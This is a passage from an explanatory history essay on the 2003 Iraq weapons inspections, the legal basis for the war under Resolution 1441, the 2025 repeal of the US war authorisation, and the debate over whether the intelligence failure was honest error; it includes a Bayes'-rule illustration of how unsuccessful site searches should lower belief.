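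The United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days* (2003) summarises the gaps that Blix described. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but it had no convincing evidence of the destruction. Blix saw strong indications that Iraq had made more and kept some. Iraq had also failed to declare enough imported growth medium to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Air force papers that UNSCOM inspectors had seen in 1998 showed that Iraq dropped 13,000 chemical bombs in the 1980s, but Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

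Blix added that Iraq did not seem, even then, to have accepted that it had to disarm. He meant this as a warning, though he later thought it a little too harsh. Something did change soon afterwards, but he suspected that the American troops gathering nearby had more to do with it than his warning did.

ElBaradei was much more positive that day. He had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. If Iraq actively helped, he expected to be able to give credible assurance within "the next few months" that none existed, and he called those months an investment in peace.

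By the second report, Iraq had handed over new papers and a list of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) welcomed the list but said the papers had not settled anything. He said his teams had found no WMD, "only a small number of empty chemical munitions". He warned against concluding that the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent existed, but said that they might.

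Blix also answered part of the speech Powell had given nine days earlier. Powell had shown two satellite pictures of trucks at a munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was cleaning up before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that Iraq had declared the site, so Iraq would have expected a visit. He said the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity".

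On 7 March Blix reported real progress, with Iraq breaking up its missiles and digging up a site where it had blown up germ bombs in 1991. Inspectors had looked for mobile germ factories and used ground-penetrating radar to search for underground ones, but had found neither. According to the UN Security Council's record, he said Iraq's efforts had picked up since the end of January, but nobody could yet tell how many questions they would settle. He thought the main remaining tasks would take "not … years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq helped and outside pressure continued.

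ElBaradei spoke next and was close to a conclusion. After addressing the aluminium tubes and the Niger documents, he reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear-weapon programme". He too qualified his finding, saying that no inspection could remove all uncertainty and that the IAEA would have to keep monitoring Iraq.

### Why ElBaradei could say more than Blix

Part of the difference was temperament. Blix thought it presumptuous to tell the Council what to do, while ElBaradei was more willing to argue for peace. But ElBaradei also had an easier question to answer, because the IAEA had concluded by 1998 that Iraq's nuclear programme was finished and only had to find out whether any of it had restarted. Enriching uranium takes large plants, a lot of electricity and specialised equipment. It can also leave radioactive traces, and IAEA teams were sampling air, water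 and soil for them. In three weeks they drove a radiation detector about 2,000 kilometres, through barracks, factories and truck parks. They could also see that much of Iraq's industry was in disrepair.

Blix had inherited a long list of unsolved questions and was looking for things that are easy to hide. A useful quantity of anthrax fits in a small room. He strongly suspected that Iraq still had some and came close to reporting that it did, but he held back after he reviewed the evidence with his scientists and decided it was not compelling. Part of that evidence was a CIA finding that the agency would not let him see.

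Blix did share his doubts in private. On 20 February he told Blair by telephone that he still tended to think Iraq was hiding weapons, but perhaps not many. He said it would be "paradoxical and absurd" for 250,000 men to invade and find very little. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blair replied that the intelligence was clear. Much of Blix's doubt had come from following that intelligence to particular places.

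### Where the tips led

Foreign intelligence agencies gave UNMOVIC about 100 suggestions of places to look, and the inspectors had time to visit about 30. None of the visits led to a weapon of mass destruction, and only three produced anything at all. An IAEA article lists the three finds as nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads. (In 2010 Blix remembered the warheads differently, as something his inspectors had found on their own at a declared site.)

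Britain contributed leads on 19 sites. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the inspectors visited seven of these, partly examined another and surveyed one more with radar. British officials later took some pride in a rate of four hits out of ten, but Blix thought they should have asked what the hits were.

Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'* compared American and British agencies' reports with UN records. It found that by mid-January the inspectors had visited 13 sites that the agencies had publicly identified as major "facilities of concern" and had reported no sign of renewed weapons work there.

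In 1991, tips had led inspectors to important parts of Iraq's nuclear programme, so Blix expected the new ones to turn something up, especially as the governments had told him he would get their best. "That shook me a bit," he said of the results, in an interview quoted in *Blix* (Penketh, 2003). He thought London and Washington should have drawn a conclusion about their sources. Many tips came from defectors, who may hope for a reward and can usually guess what their questioners want to hear.

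### How much should thirty empty sites change a belief?

An empty site does not prove that a country has no weapons, and thirty do not either. They should still make the weapons seem less likely, and Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, shows by how much. In its simplest form the rule uses odds:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)*

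Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, which is odds of 9 to 1. Inspectors then visit 30 suggested sites and find no weapons. This result is certain if Iraq has none. If Iraq does have weapons, and each visit has a 10 per cent chance of finding some, the chance that all 30 visits fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042. The new odds are 9 × 0.042, or about 0.38 to 1, so the official should now be only about 28 per cent sure.

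These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the 10 per cent:

| Chance of success per visit, if weapons exist | Chance of 30 failures, if weapons exist | Belief in weapons after 30 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 28% |
| 5% | 21% | 66% |
| 1% | 74% | 87% |
| 0 | 100% | 90% |

An official who thinks that inspectors have no chance of finding anything will learn nothing from their failure, however many sites they visit.

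Nobody knows the right figure for Iraq, but it should depend on what the inspectors were looking for. They could have missed a few vials in almost any number of visits, but hundreds of tons of chemical agent spread around army units should have been harder to miss. The 30 visits were therefore better evidence against the large stockpile in the October estimate than against a small hidden reserve.

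The starting belief matters too. Somebody who began 99 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons would still be about 81 per cent sure after 30 visits that found nothing, if each had a 10 per cent chance of finding any that existed. No number of such visits would change the mind of somebody who began at 100 per cent, which is what Cheney's "no doubt" means if taken literally.

The example also assumes that the visits are independent, so one failure does not make the next more likely. That was probably untrue, since several tips may have come from the same bad source. Suppose there is an even chance that all the tips are worthless, and that otherwise each has a 20 per cent chance of success. The average chance of success is still 10 per cent, but the chance of 30 failures if Iraq has weapons is now about one in two, because worthless tips always fail. The failures therefore reduce belief that Iraq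 has weapons only from 90 to about 82 per cent.

On these numbers, if the weapons do exist, the tips were almost certainly worthless. The official can keep believing in the weapons only by no longer trusting the sources, and if the 90 per cent rested on those same sources, that figure has to come down as well. Blix made the same complaint more bluntly when Associated Press (2010) quoted him as saying that people who were "100 percent certain" of the weapons had "less than zero percent knowledge" of where they were.

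### When finding nothing counts for nothing

Some officials had an argument for expecting inspections to fail. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said on television on 9 March that the IAEA had missed Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, 1995 and 1998. If inspectors often miss things, their failure to find something is only weak evidence that it isn't there.

Blix had run the IAEA for most of that period and disputed the examples. Before the Gulf War, he said, the agency's member states had allowed it to check only what a country declared. The papers that came to light in 1995 described a crash programme from 1990 and 1991 that had already failed. He had no idea what the agency was supposed to have missed in 1998. The inspectors of 2003 could go anywhere without warning, so they were much more likely to find a nuclear programme than inspectors had been in 1990.

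UNSCOM's record gave the sceptics a better argument, as Blix pointed out. UNSCOM had hardly ever found a weapon that Iraq was hiding. Nearly everything it destroyed was either declared by Iraq or at a declared site, and it had destroyed most of that by the end of 1994. The record alone does not show whether this was because inspectors are bad at finding hidden weapons or because very little was left to find after 1994.

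So it was reasonable to think the inspectors were unlikely to succeed, but not to treat their failures as a sign that the weapons were there and well hidden, as the CIA had done with the "years of fruitless searches" for mobile germ factories. If finding weapons at a site would have made an official more confident that Iraq had them, finding none must make that official at least slightly less confident. Otherwise every possible result supports the accusation and inspections are pointless.

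Iraq may have emptied a site before the inspectors came, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Powell offered his pictures of the trucks, which Blix was able to examine and found weak.

The governments also had trouble keeping their position consistent. If their intelligence was as good as Blair and Powell told the public, visits to the sites the governments had chosen should have had a fair chance of success, and the failures should have worried them a great deal. If the tips were poor, it is hard to see why the governments were so confident about the weapons.

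In early March one of the inspectors' own papers was used against them. UNMOVIC had compiled a long working paper that grouped the unsolved questions into clusters, to help it choose which to tackle first. Blix released it early because he thought it could help Britain draft a list of tests for Iraq. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, read it on the plane to New York and was astonished at how much Iraq had concealed and obstructed. By Blix's account, most of this dated from the 1990s and was already available in UNSCOM's reports, and he was then telling the Council that Iraq was behaving much better. He was sorry to see a paper meant to guide further inspections used to argue that they were pointless.

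### Proving that something does not exist

Iraqi officials complained to Blix that they were being asked to prove a negative. They thought they should be presumed innocent until proven guilty. He replied that people would laugh at him if he presumed innocence of a country that had possessed these weapons. He said he would assume neither guilt nor innocence and would look for evidence. He admitted that the task was hard for Iraq, but thought it was harder for him because Iraq had the archives and the people.

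This seems a fair way to divide the work, and it has succeeded elsewhere. South Africa built nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and then won the world's confidence by cooperating fully with the IAEA for two years. In February 2003, a South African delegation was in Baghdad to explain how their country had done this.

It was late for Iraq to follow that example, because Iraq said it had no records of the weapons it secretly destroyed in 1991. In February it proposed testing the soil where it had poured away its anthrax to work out how much it had dumped. Blix, who was not a scientist, wondered whether anyone could measure ten litres of milk ten years after pouring it on the ground. Even if the test had worked perfectly, the inspectors would still have needed to know how much anthrax Iraq had made.

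The excavation of the germ bombs went better because metal lasts. Inspectors watched Iraqi teams recover the remains of 104 bombs, besides those UNSCOM had already dug up, and liquid from two of them tested positive for anthrax. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that Iraq's account of this site had turned out "fairly correct".

The tests that Britain proposed in March were poorly suited to a country with nothing to hand over. One required Iraq to account for its anthrax, and another concerned the mobile germ factories. Those factories did not exist, so the most Iraq could do was help search for them, and Blix's staff were already discussing roadblocks and helicopter patrols with Iraqi officials. Blix had advised the British that every test must be "doable", but he later doubted that all of them were. In particular, he doubted that the Iraqis would have dared to mention the anthrax they had dumped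 near Saddam's palace.

### Why an innocent Iraq looked guilty

Blix never quite understood why Iraq had endured twelve years of sanctions, and then an invasion, over weapons it did not have. Several explanations emerged after the war, and they fit together fairly well.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, starts with Iraq's past lies. Iraq's leaders wanted sanctions lifted. If they kept denying things, the sanctions would stay, but if they confessed to more, they would show that they had lied before, and the sanctions would probably still stay. So they argued about how much to reveal, and ended up confessing to some things and denying others.

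In a passage reproduced in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, Gudrun Harrer, who wrote a history of the nuclear inspections, describes how this looked from the Iraqi side. Iraq had a machine for winding carbon fibre that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten, and declaring it would only have made them ask what else was missing. For years Iraq had admitted little beyond what the inspectors were about to discover anyway, so any new admission looked like another forced concession.

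Iraq had some reason to expect this. When it finally gave UNMOVIC the air force papers, everybody agreed they were genuine. Blix said he was encouraged to have them, and in the same report he rightly told the Council that they left 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. An Iraqi official who had argued against handing over the papers would still have felt vindicated.

A better-known explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies to wonder whether he still had the weapons. He believed that chemical weapons had helped save him in the war with Iran and had deterred the United States from removing him in 1991, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* recounts that George Piro of the FBI, who questioned Saddam after his capture, concluded that he had given up the weapons but wanted to leave some doubt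 to deter Iran. One of Saddam's generals called this "deterrence by doubt".

The theory that Saddam was bluffing about having weapons probably contains some truth, but it explains the 1990s better than the last few months before the invasion. Saddam might also have preferred, after his defeat, to be remembered as having had a clever plan. Iraq spent the winter before the war denying that it had such weapons, opening its palaces and destroying its missiles. Blix had heard the theory by June 2003 and thought it "a little peculiar" that anyone would keep up such a bluff until the day he was invaded. According to Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*, Saddam decided in late 2002 to cooperate and show that Iraq was clean.

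Saddam also had poor control over what his government did and knew. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a principal-agent problem, in which a ruler depends on subordinates who know more than he does and have their own interests to protect. People were afraid to bring Saddam bad news. The Middle East Forum article quotes a finding that his scientists "always reported the next wonder weapon was right around the corner". A postwar study commissioned by the US government, based on captured records and interviews with former officials, found that some senior Iraqis still thought months later that their country might have a hidden arsenal, though none claimed to have seen it.

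In such a government, even an order to tell the truth might not have worked. In a 2023 lecture, Braut-Hegghammer used new primary sources to show that officials were still disagreeing in the last months about what to disclose and what to deny.

Blix thought Iraqi officials also acted out of pride. They resisted surveillance flights by American U-2 aircraft, even though the Security Council had required Iraq to allow them. They agreed in February, after he proposed using French, Russian and German aircraft too. He thought an international operation felt less humiliating to them than an American one.

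This makes Iraq's evasiveness weaker evidence of hidden weapons, because Iraq would probably have been evasive, and had gaps in its records, with or without them. Few people could have known all the reasons for the evasiveness in 2003, but Iraq's earlier lies and the terror inside the regime were well known. Analysts could have asked how an Iraq with no weapons and a long record of lying would behave, and the answer would have been much like what they saw.

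### Cooperation under threat

At the meeting of 7 March, Powell did not deny that Iraq was cooperating more, but he attributed its limited progress to the large army on its borders. Straw made much the same argument. Both inferred that Saddam had not really decided to disarm and was giving up as little as he could. According to the United Nations summary of his speech, Straw said that it might take time "to fabricate further falsehoods" but that the truth took only seconds to tell.

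The military build-up did help to make Iraq cooperate with the inspectors. ElBaradei told the Security Council that international pressure might explain Iraq's new helpfulness, and the Russian foreign minister, who opposed the war, gave the build-up some of the credit. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that "the pressure was the one that moved the Iraqis", and that without it his teams would probably not have got as far as they did. He also conceded to Rice that Iraq had not given the immediate cooperation the Council had demanded.

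Straw's remark about the truth is less convincing. A country can reveal a secret stockpile in seconds. It can also truthfully deny having one in seconds, as Iraq had, but it then needs months to persuade anyone. Cooperation under threat can still produce good evidence. Whatever its motives, Iraq did break up the missiles, and the bomb fragments it dug up were genuine.

If the threat was working, that was a reason to keep it up, at least for a while, but a threat on this scale could not last. Blix believed that about 100,000 troops might have been enough to keep Iraq cooperating, and that the invasion became almost unstoppable once the number rose to 250,000 and the hot season drew near. The alternative was to contain Iraq with inspections for years, but he saw that the Security Council might get tired and let its guard down, as it had before.

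Nobody can be sure what a few more months of inspections would have produced. Blix expected more of the American and British allegations to be discredited, which would have made an invasion harder to justify by April or May, but he did not expect to resolve everything. In its last report on the inspections, in May 2003, UNMOVIC admitted that they had not shortened the list of open questions. Blix thought the best hope of answering them was to interview the people who had destroyed the weapons in 1991. Iraq had supplied the names of some who had helped to get rid of the anthrax, but the inspectors left on 18 March, before they could talk to them.

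## The decision for war and who was entitled to make it

The inspectors left because an invasion was coming, not because Iraq had stopped them working. The American and British governments had decided that Iraq had wasted its last chance to disarm, but most members of the Security Council had not reached that conclusion.

A law that permits force in an emergency needs a condition for using it and someone to judge whether that condition has been met. When the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1441 in November 2002, its members set a condition but deliberately left open who could decide that it had been met. A month earlier, the US Congress had left that judgement to the president.

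### What the Council agreed

All fifteen members, Syria included, voted for the resolution after about eight weeks of negotiation. The later argument turned on six paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)*:

| Paragraph | What the Council decided |
|---|---|
| 1 | Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, including the 1991 ceasefire terms |
| 2 | Iraq gets "a final opportunity to comply", under tougher inspections |
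| 4 | False statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, and any failure to comply and cooperate fully, will be a further material breach, to be reported to the Council "for assessment" |
| 11 | Blix and ElBaradei must report at once any interference with inspections or failure to disarm |
| 12 | The Council will meet as soon as it receives a report, "in order to consider the situation" |
| 13 | The Council has repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences" |

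The phrase "material breach" comes from treaty law, as the American Society of International Law explained in *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*. It means a violation of something essential to an agreement's purpose, and it can release the other parties from their obligations. Diplomats widely understood "serious consequences" to include armed force.

The Council found Iraq in breach of its disarmament obligations in paragraph 1, gave it a final chance to comply in paragraph 2 and described in paragraph 4 what would count as a further breach. After a further breach the Council would meet, but nobody had written down what would happen if the meeting ended without agreement.

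The British ambassador to the UN, Jeremy Greenstock, described the American position and that of France and Russia as "irreconcilable". The Iraq Inquiry found that the drafters got round this by leaving the resolution deliberately ambiguous about how serious Iraq's failure to comply had to be, who would judge it, and whether the Council would have to pass a second resolution before anyone used force. The ambiguity made a unanimous vote possible, but it also let each side later claim to have won.

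The speeches after the vote, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002), show that members understood the resolution differently. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", but added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop any state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. Greenstock also said there was no automaticity, and promised that any breach would come back to the Council "for discussion". Before the vote he had told reporters that Britain would deal with Iraqi non-compliance "in the second stage", according to UN News' *Security Council discusses latest draft resolution on Iraq, plans further talks* (2002).

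France's ambassador said the Council would keep control at each stage and would judge how serious any violation was. He welcomed the removal of "all ambiguity" on this point. China also spoke of two stages, and Russia warned against "unilateral interpretation" of the text. The clearest statements came from smaller members. Mexico said force would need the Council's explicit authorisation in advance, and Ireland said it was for the Council to decide on any further action.

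Almost everyone on the Security Council welcomed the fact that Resolution 1441 did not automatically authorize force, but the Americans thought this only required the Council to meet before a war, while the Mexicans thought the Council had to vote to authorize one.

### Reviving a permission from 1990

The American and British case relied on what lawyers call the revival argument. Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general and the British government's chief legal adviser, explained it in secret advice to Blair dated 7 March 2003, which the press printed two years later as *Full text* (2005). It has four steps:

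1. In resolution 678, passed in November 1990, the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region.
2. The 1991 ceasefire suspended that permission but did not end it.
3. A sufficiently serious breach of the ceasefire destroys its basis and revives the permission.
4. In resolution 1441 the Council found such a breach, and decided in advance that any further failure by Iraq would be another one.

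Britain had relied on the first three steps when it took part in military action against Iraq in January 1993 and December 1998. Goldsmith accepted them too, although he warned Blair that few academic lawyers did.

Britain and the United States disagreed about who could decide that Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms badly enough to justify force. The Americans thought this was a matter of objective fact that any state could assess for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other country that agreed with them. The British view was that only the Council could decide, because it had set the terms. Britain therefore needed a resolution that gave it the right to use force, while the United States, which believed it already had that right, wanted one that did not limit it.

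Both governments relied heavily on the wording of paragraph 12, in which the Council promised to "consider" the situation but not to "decide" what to do. France and Russia had proposed wording that would have required a decision, but the other negotiators had not accepted it. American officials told Goldsmith that the French had known exactly what they were voting for.

Goldsmith was impressed by their sincerity but noticed how little evidence he had. The negotiations were mostly private and there was no agreed record. In *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March*, a transcription that includes the later paragraphs, he mentions only a couple of telegrams in which French negotiators admitted knowing that Washington would reject a text requiring another decision. The French might have accepted "consider" because it was vague enough for them to keep arguing for a second resolution.

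On the other reading, the Council had to make a new decision. The word "assessment" in paragraph 4 would be odd if there were nothing left to assess. Paragraph 12 gave the purpose of the meeting as securing "international peace and security", a phrase from the part of the UN Charter that makes the Council responsible for identifying threats and choosing the response. If no decision was necessary, the meeting was a formality. Goldsmith conceded that on the American reading, force could go ahead even if "an overwhelming majority of the Council were opposed".

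It is hard to believe that Mexico, Ireland and Syria thought they were voting to let two members start a war after hearing everybody else object. But the text they voted for lacked the one sentence that would have ruled this out, and the American ambassador told them in the same meeting how his government read it. The wording slightly favours the American reading, but most members described the text's purpose in a way that supports the other.

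Britain's legal case for war could rest only on Iraq's failure to cooperate. Goldsmith advised that self-defence required an actual or imminent attack, that international law did not recognise the broader American doctrine of striking first against a future danger, and that regime change could not be the objective. The public case, however, was based on the danger from Iraq's weapons. In January, Blair argued on television that a failure to cooperate fully was reason enough for war, whether or not inspectors found any weapons.

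### The second resolution that never came to a vote

Blair and his ministers had expected to go back to the Council if Iraq committed a further breach. Blair also needed a new resolution to win over Parliament. Bush agreed on 31 January to seek one as a favour to an ally. According to the diary of Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, Bush said in March that the second resolution was "for the benefit of Great Britain".

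Britain, the United States and Spain proposed a draft resolution on 24 February declaring that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. It attracted little support. France, Germany and Russia replied that the conditions for using force had not been met and that inspections should continue.

In a revised draft on 7 March, the sponsors proposed that Iraq would have failed to comply unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. A Council decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Normally the countries that wanted force would have needed such a decision, but under this draft the countries that wanted more inspections would have needed one, and the United States or Britain could have vetoed it.

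The resolution's sponsors never had the votes to pass it. On 10 March Powell counted seven solid supporters, with Mexico, Chile and Pakistan uncertain. The same day President Jacques Chirac announced that France would veto the resolution. On 16 March the British, American and Spanish ambassadors agreed to withdraw the draft while "casting heavy blame on the French". Straw later told the Commons that Chirac had ruled out any ultimatum "whatever the circumstances", and that one country had thereby put agreement out of reach.

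France did make agreement much harder, partly because Chile was reluctant to join a vote that a French veto would make pointless. But a veto would have mattered legally only if nine members had supported the draft. Goldsmith had also told Blair that the law contained no exception for an "unreasonable veto". Blair admitted privately to a cabinet colleague that losing a vote "might cause legal difficulties", so he had a good reason not to hold one.

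### How the British advice changed

The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* follows Goldsmith's opinion over four months:

- **November 2002:** Goldsmith tells Blair's chief of staff that he is "not at all optimistic" about force without a second resolution. Straw reads the text as telling Iraq to comply "or else". Goldsmith answers that the question is "who was to decide the 'or else'".
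- **14 January 2003:** In a draft for Blair, he writes that resolution 1441 does not by itself authorise force.
- **27 February:** After talks with Greenstock and with American lawyers, he tells Blair's officials that there is a "reasonable case" for the revival argument.
- **7 March:** He repeats this in his formal advice, but calls a second resolution the "safest legal course" and warns that a court might well disagree with the reasonable case.
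- **13 March:** He tells his staff that the "better view" is that force would be lawful.
- **17 March:** He publishes a short answer to a parliamentary question in which authority to use force simply "exists".

Between 7 and 13 March, the head of the armed forces, Admiral Michael Boyce, and the government's senior civil service lawyer both asked for a plain yes or no on whether the war was lawful, because their people might be personally liable if it was not. Goldsmith told the inquiry that he was answering "a different question" and had not found a new legal argument. He said he was not influenced by the consequences for the government or the prospect of bringing the troops home, and he denied newspaper reports that two of Blair's allies had pressed him into his answer.

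The request was reasonable, and a lawyer who is required to choose a position will do so, but the choice did not make the law any clearer than it had been on 7 March. The published answer left out the competing arguments. Michael Wood, the senior Foreign Office lawyer, said that by the weekend before the invasion the legal team was in "advocacy mode".

### Who checked the facts

Even on Goldsmith's view, the permission to use force revived only if Iraq really had failed to comply. On 7 March he told Blair that this required "hard evidence", and that the views of the inspectors would be "highly significant". On 14 March his office wrote to ask Blair's office whether the prime minister was sure that Iraq had committed further breaches, since this was "a judgement for the Prime Minister". Blair's office replied the next day that it was his "unequivocal view" that Iraq had done so. The reply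 repeated the words of paragraph 4 and did not mention the inspectors.

The Iraq Inquiry found that Blair had neither asked for nor received considered advice on the evidence before giving this answer. It could not tell what specific grounds he had used. Blair said he had gone back over Blix's reports and seen that Iraq was not cooperating properly, particularly on interviews with scientists. That was true, and Blix had said on 7 March that Iraq's recent efforts did not amount to immediate cooperation.

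If any failure to cooperate fully counted as a material breach, Iraq had plainly committed one, and it could hardly have avoided doing so, with or without weapons. Straw told the inquiry that "the obligation on them was not to comply a bit", but in November 2002 he had told Parliament that a material breach meant "something significant". According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, France and Russia worried during the negotiations that the original American and British wording set too low a threshold for war.

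Blair told the Commons that every Security Council member accepted that Iraq's December declaration was false. The declaration had serious omissions, but its main claim, that Iraq had no WMD, was true.

Goldsmith later argued that Blair had not decided whether there was a material breach, because only the Council could do that. In his view, the Council had already decided in paragraph 4 that any failure to comply would be a material breach, so Blair had to decide only whether Iraq had complied. The distinction is coherent, but in practice it let a government that wanted to use force judge the facts and then attribute the legal consequence to the Council.

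It was just as uncertain whether the required procedure had been followed. The Foreign Office asserted on 17 March that the Council had regularly "considered" Iraq's failures, as paragraph 12 required. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone in government had examined whether the inspectors' routine briefings counted as reports of a breach under paragraph 11, or whether the debates that followed counted as the meeting the Council had promised.

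The cabinet met on the afternoon of 17 March. Ministers had Goldsmith's published answer, but not his advice of ten days earlier or the exchange of letters. Most of those who gave evidence thought the attorney general's job was simply to tell them whether the war was legal, and the inquiry found "little appetite" to question him. It concluded that the cabinet had not been misled but should have known about the uncertainties. The legal view that ministers relied on depended in turn on facts from Blair. Goldsmith said that, like any lawyer, he was "dependent upon the facts from his client". Blair had taken no formal advice on whether those facts were enough.

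Others in London thought the war would be illegal. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned over the decision, as Bindman recounts in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war*. On 18 March two barristers, Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy, published an opinion that an attack without a new resolution would break international law, according to MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq* (2003).

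### Not a last resort

The Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that "the diplomatic options had not at that stage been exhausted" and that military action was therefore not a last resort. Inspectors were still working, Iraq's cooperation was improving, and Blix had asked for months more. The inquiry also found that the US administration alone had determined the timing.

Everybody knew those facts in March 2003, so this finding does not depend on hindsight about the weapons. Straw argued at the time that more inspections would let Saddam prolong the process indefinitely. He may have been right to worry about that, but it was a reason to set a later deadline. Straw himself had suggested to Powell in December that they postpone military action if inspections and the threat of force were containing Saddam.

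Chilcot called the way the government settled the legal basis for the war "far from satisfactory", in remarks quoted by The Press and Journal's *Chilcot inquiry*. His report did not say whether the invasion was illegal, as The Journal's *Tony Blair led the UK into Iraq war* noted.

### What Congress handed over

There was less doubt under American law about who could decide. In October 2002, before the inspectors returned to Iraq, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq. It let the president use the armed forces as he judged necessary to defend the country against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq" and to enforce the relevant UN resolutions.

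The president had to send congressional leaders a formal determination no later than 48 hours after the fighting began. He had to state that diplomacy and other peaceful means alone would not adequately protect the United States or were unlikely to get the UN resolutions enforced, and that using force was consistent with continuing to act against terrorists. In effect, he only had to state his own opinion, since he did not have to show that Iraq had any weapons and no court, inspector or committee had to agree with him.

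Congress required regular reports but set no end date for the power it granted. The Council's 1990 permission had no end date either, and formally ending it would have taken another resolution, which the United States or Britain could have vetoed. Britain could therefore use a decision about freeing Kuwait as its legal basis for invading Iraq more than twelve years later.

The American authorisation also outlived its purpose. The Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that the weapons did not exist, and Saddam died in 2006. Yet presidents of both parties kept citing the Iraq authorisations for operations in Iraq and the surrounding region, according to the American Society of International Law. In January 2020 President Donald Trump cited the 2002 law as authority for killing Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general whose country had fought Saddam's Iraq for most of the 1980s.

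Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) describes the years of attempts to repeal the 2002 authorisation for the Iraq war. The House of Representatives voted for repeal in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the Senate did so in 2023. JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) explains that the votes of 2021 and 2023 did not lead to repeal because they fell in different sessions of Congress. In 2025 both chambers put repeal into their versions of the annual defence bill. Trump signed the bill on 18 December, ending the 2002 authorisation and its 1991 predecessor. Congress had not repealed a war authorisation since 1971.

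By then the repeal was hardly controversial. The section ending the 1991 authorisation was a single sentence on page 290 of a 3,086-page act, according to *Empowered and Audacious Win* (2026) by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that had campaigned for the repeal. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, called the 2002 law a "dangerous blank check" in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Issues Statement on NDAA* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025). Chip Roy, a Republican, complained about authorisations that remain in force for decades after circumstances have changed.

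An automatic expiry ends an emergency power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. With one in place, presidents who wanted to keep the power would have had to win a vote for it every few years. Instead, opponents had to get a repeal through both chambers and then past the president, who had the most to lose from it. In his first term, Trump had threatened to veto a repeal.

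## Was the emergency fabricated, inflated or mistaken?

No official inquiry found that a government had told anyone to invent evidence against Iraq. Since 2003, people have argued about how far the agencies and politicians otherwise acted in good faith. Some think the agencies made an honest mistake and the politicians believed them. Others think the politicians wanted a war, let the agencies know it, and then exaggerated what the agencies gave them.

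### The case for honest error

In *Case Study*, the presidential commission blamed thin collection, poor checking of sources and analysis that relied on assumptions. Every analyst it interviewed denied that political pressure had changed any of their judgements. The CIA ombudsman who investigates complaints that analysts are bending their work to please officials heard the same thing in November 2003. He thought the Iraq analysts had been under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, but the pressure was to produce a lot of work quickly for very senior people.

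The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sought out complaints that analysts had been pressed to change their assessments. When its chairman, Pat Roberts, asked for them at a hearing in June 2003, one man stood up, but his complaint was that an under secretary of state had berated him over a speech about Cuba. A Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said that people knew which assessments Pentagon civilians would welcome, but he could not name one on Iraq that had changed as a result. In 2004 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of pressure on the weapons judgements, and it reached the same conclusion about Cheney's visits to the CIA.

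In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2011) writes that he first suspected political pressure but changed his mind, mostly because of comparisons that the inquiries had neglected. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and they had no reason to please Bush. The CIA began calling the aluminium tubes centrifuge parts in the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure to do so. The pressure was heaviest over whether Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, but when officials repeatedly asked for proof, the agencies kept answering that they had no credible evidence.

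The first comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because the foreign services' judgments were not independent. Germany had supplied Curveball's story, and France had relied on the forged Niger papers. But Jervis only needs to show that a service could reach the wrong answer without pressure from an American politician, and many did.

Jervis still thinks the agencies were far too certain. He says their evidence would have been enough to find against Saddam in a civil court, where a claim need only be more likely than not, but not to convict him in a criminal one. He also points out that nobody proposed the explanation that turned out to be true. At least one good witness, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, had supported it. After fleeing in 1995, he told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. But the public heard that he had said the programmes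 were continuing. Jervis cannot explain who spread that version or why the agencies paid so little attention to what Kamel had really said.

But he goes too far in doubting that the true story fitted the available evidence any better than the false one. It plainly did for the tubes, and by March 2003 it fitted most of what the inspectors had seen.

### Ordering a conclusion and rewarding it

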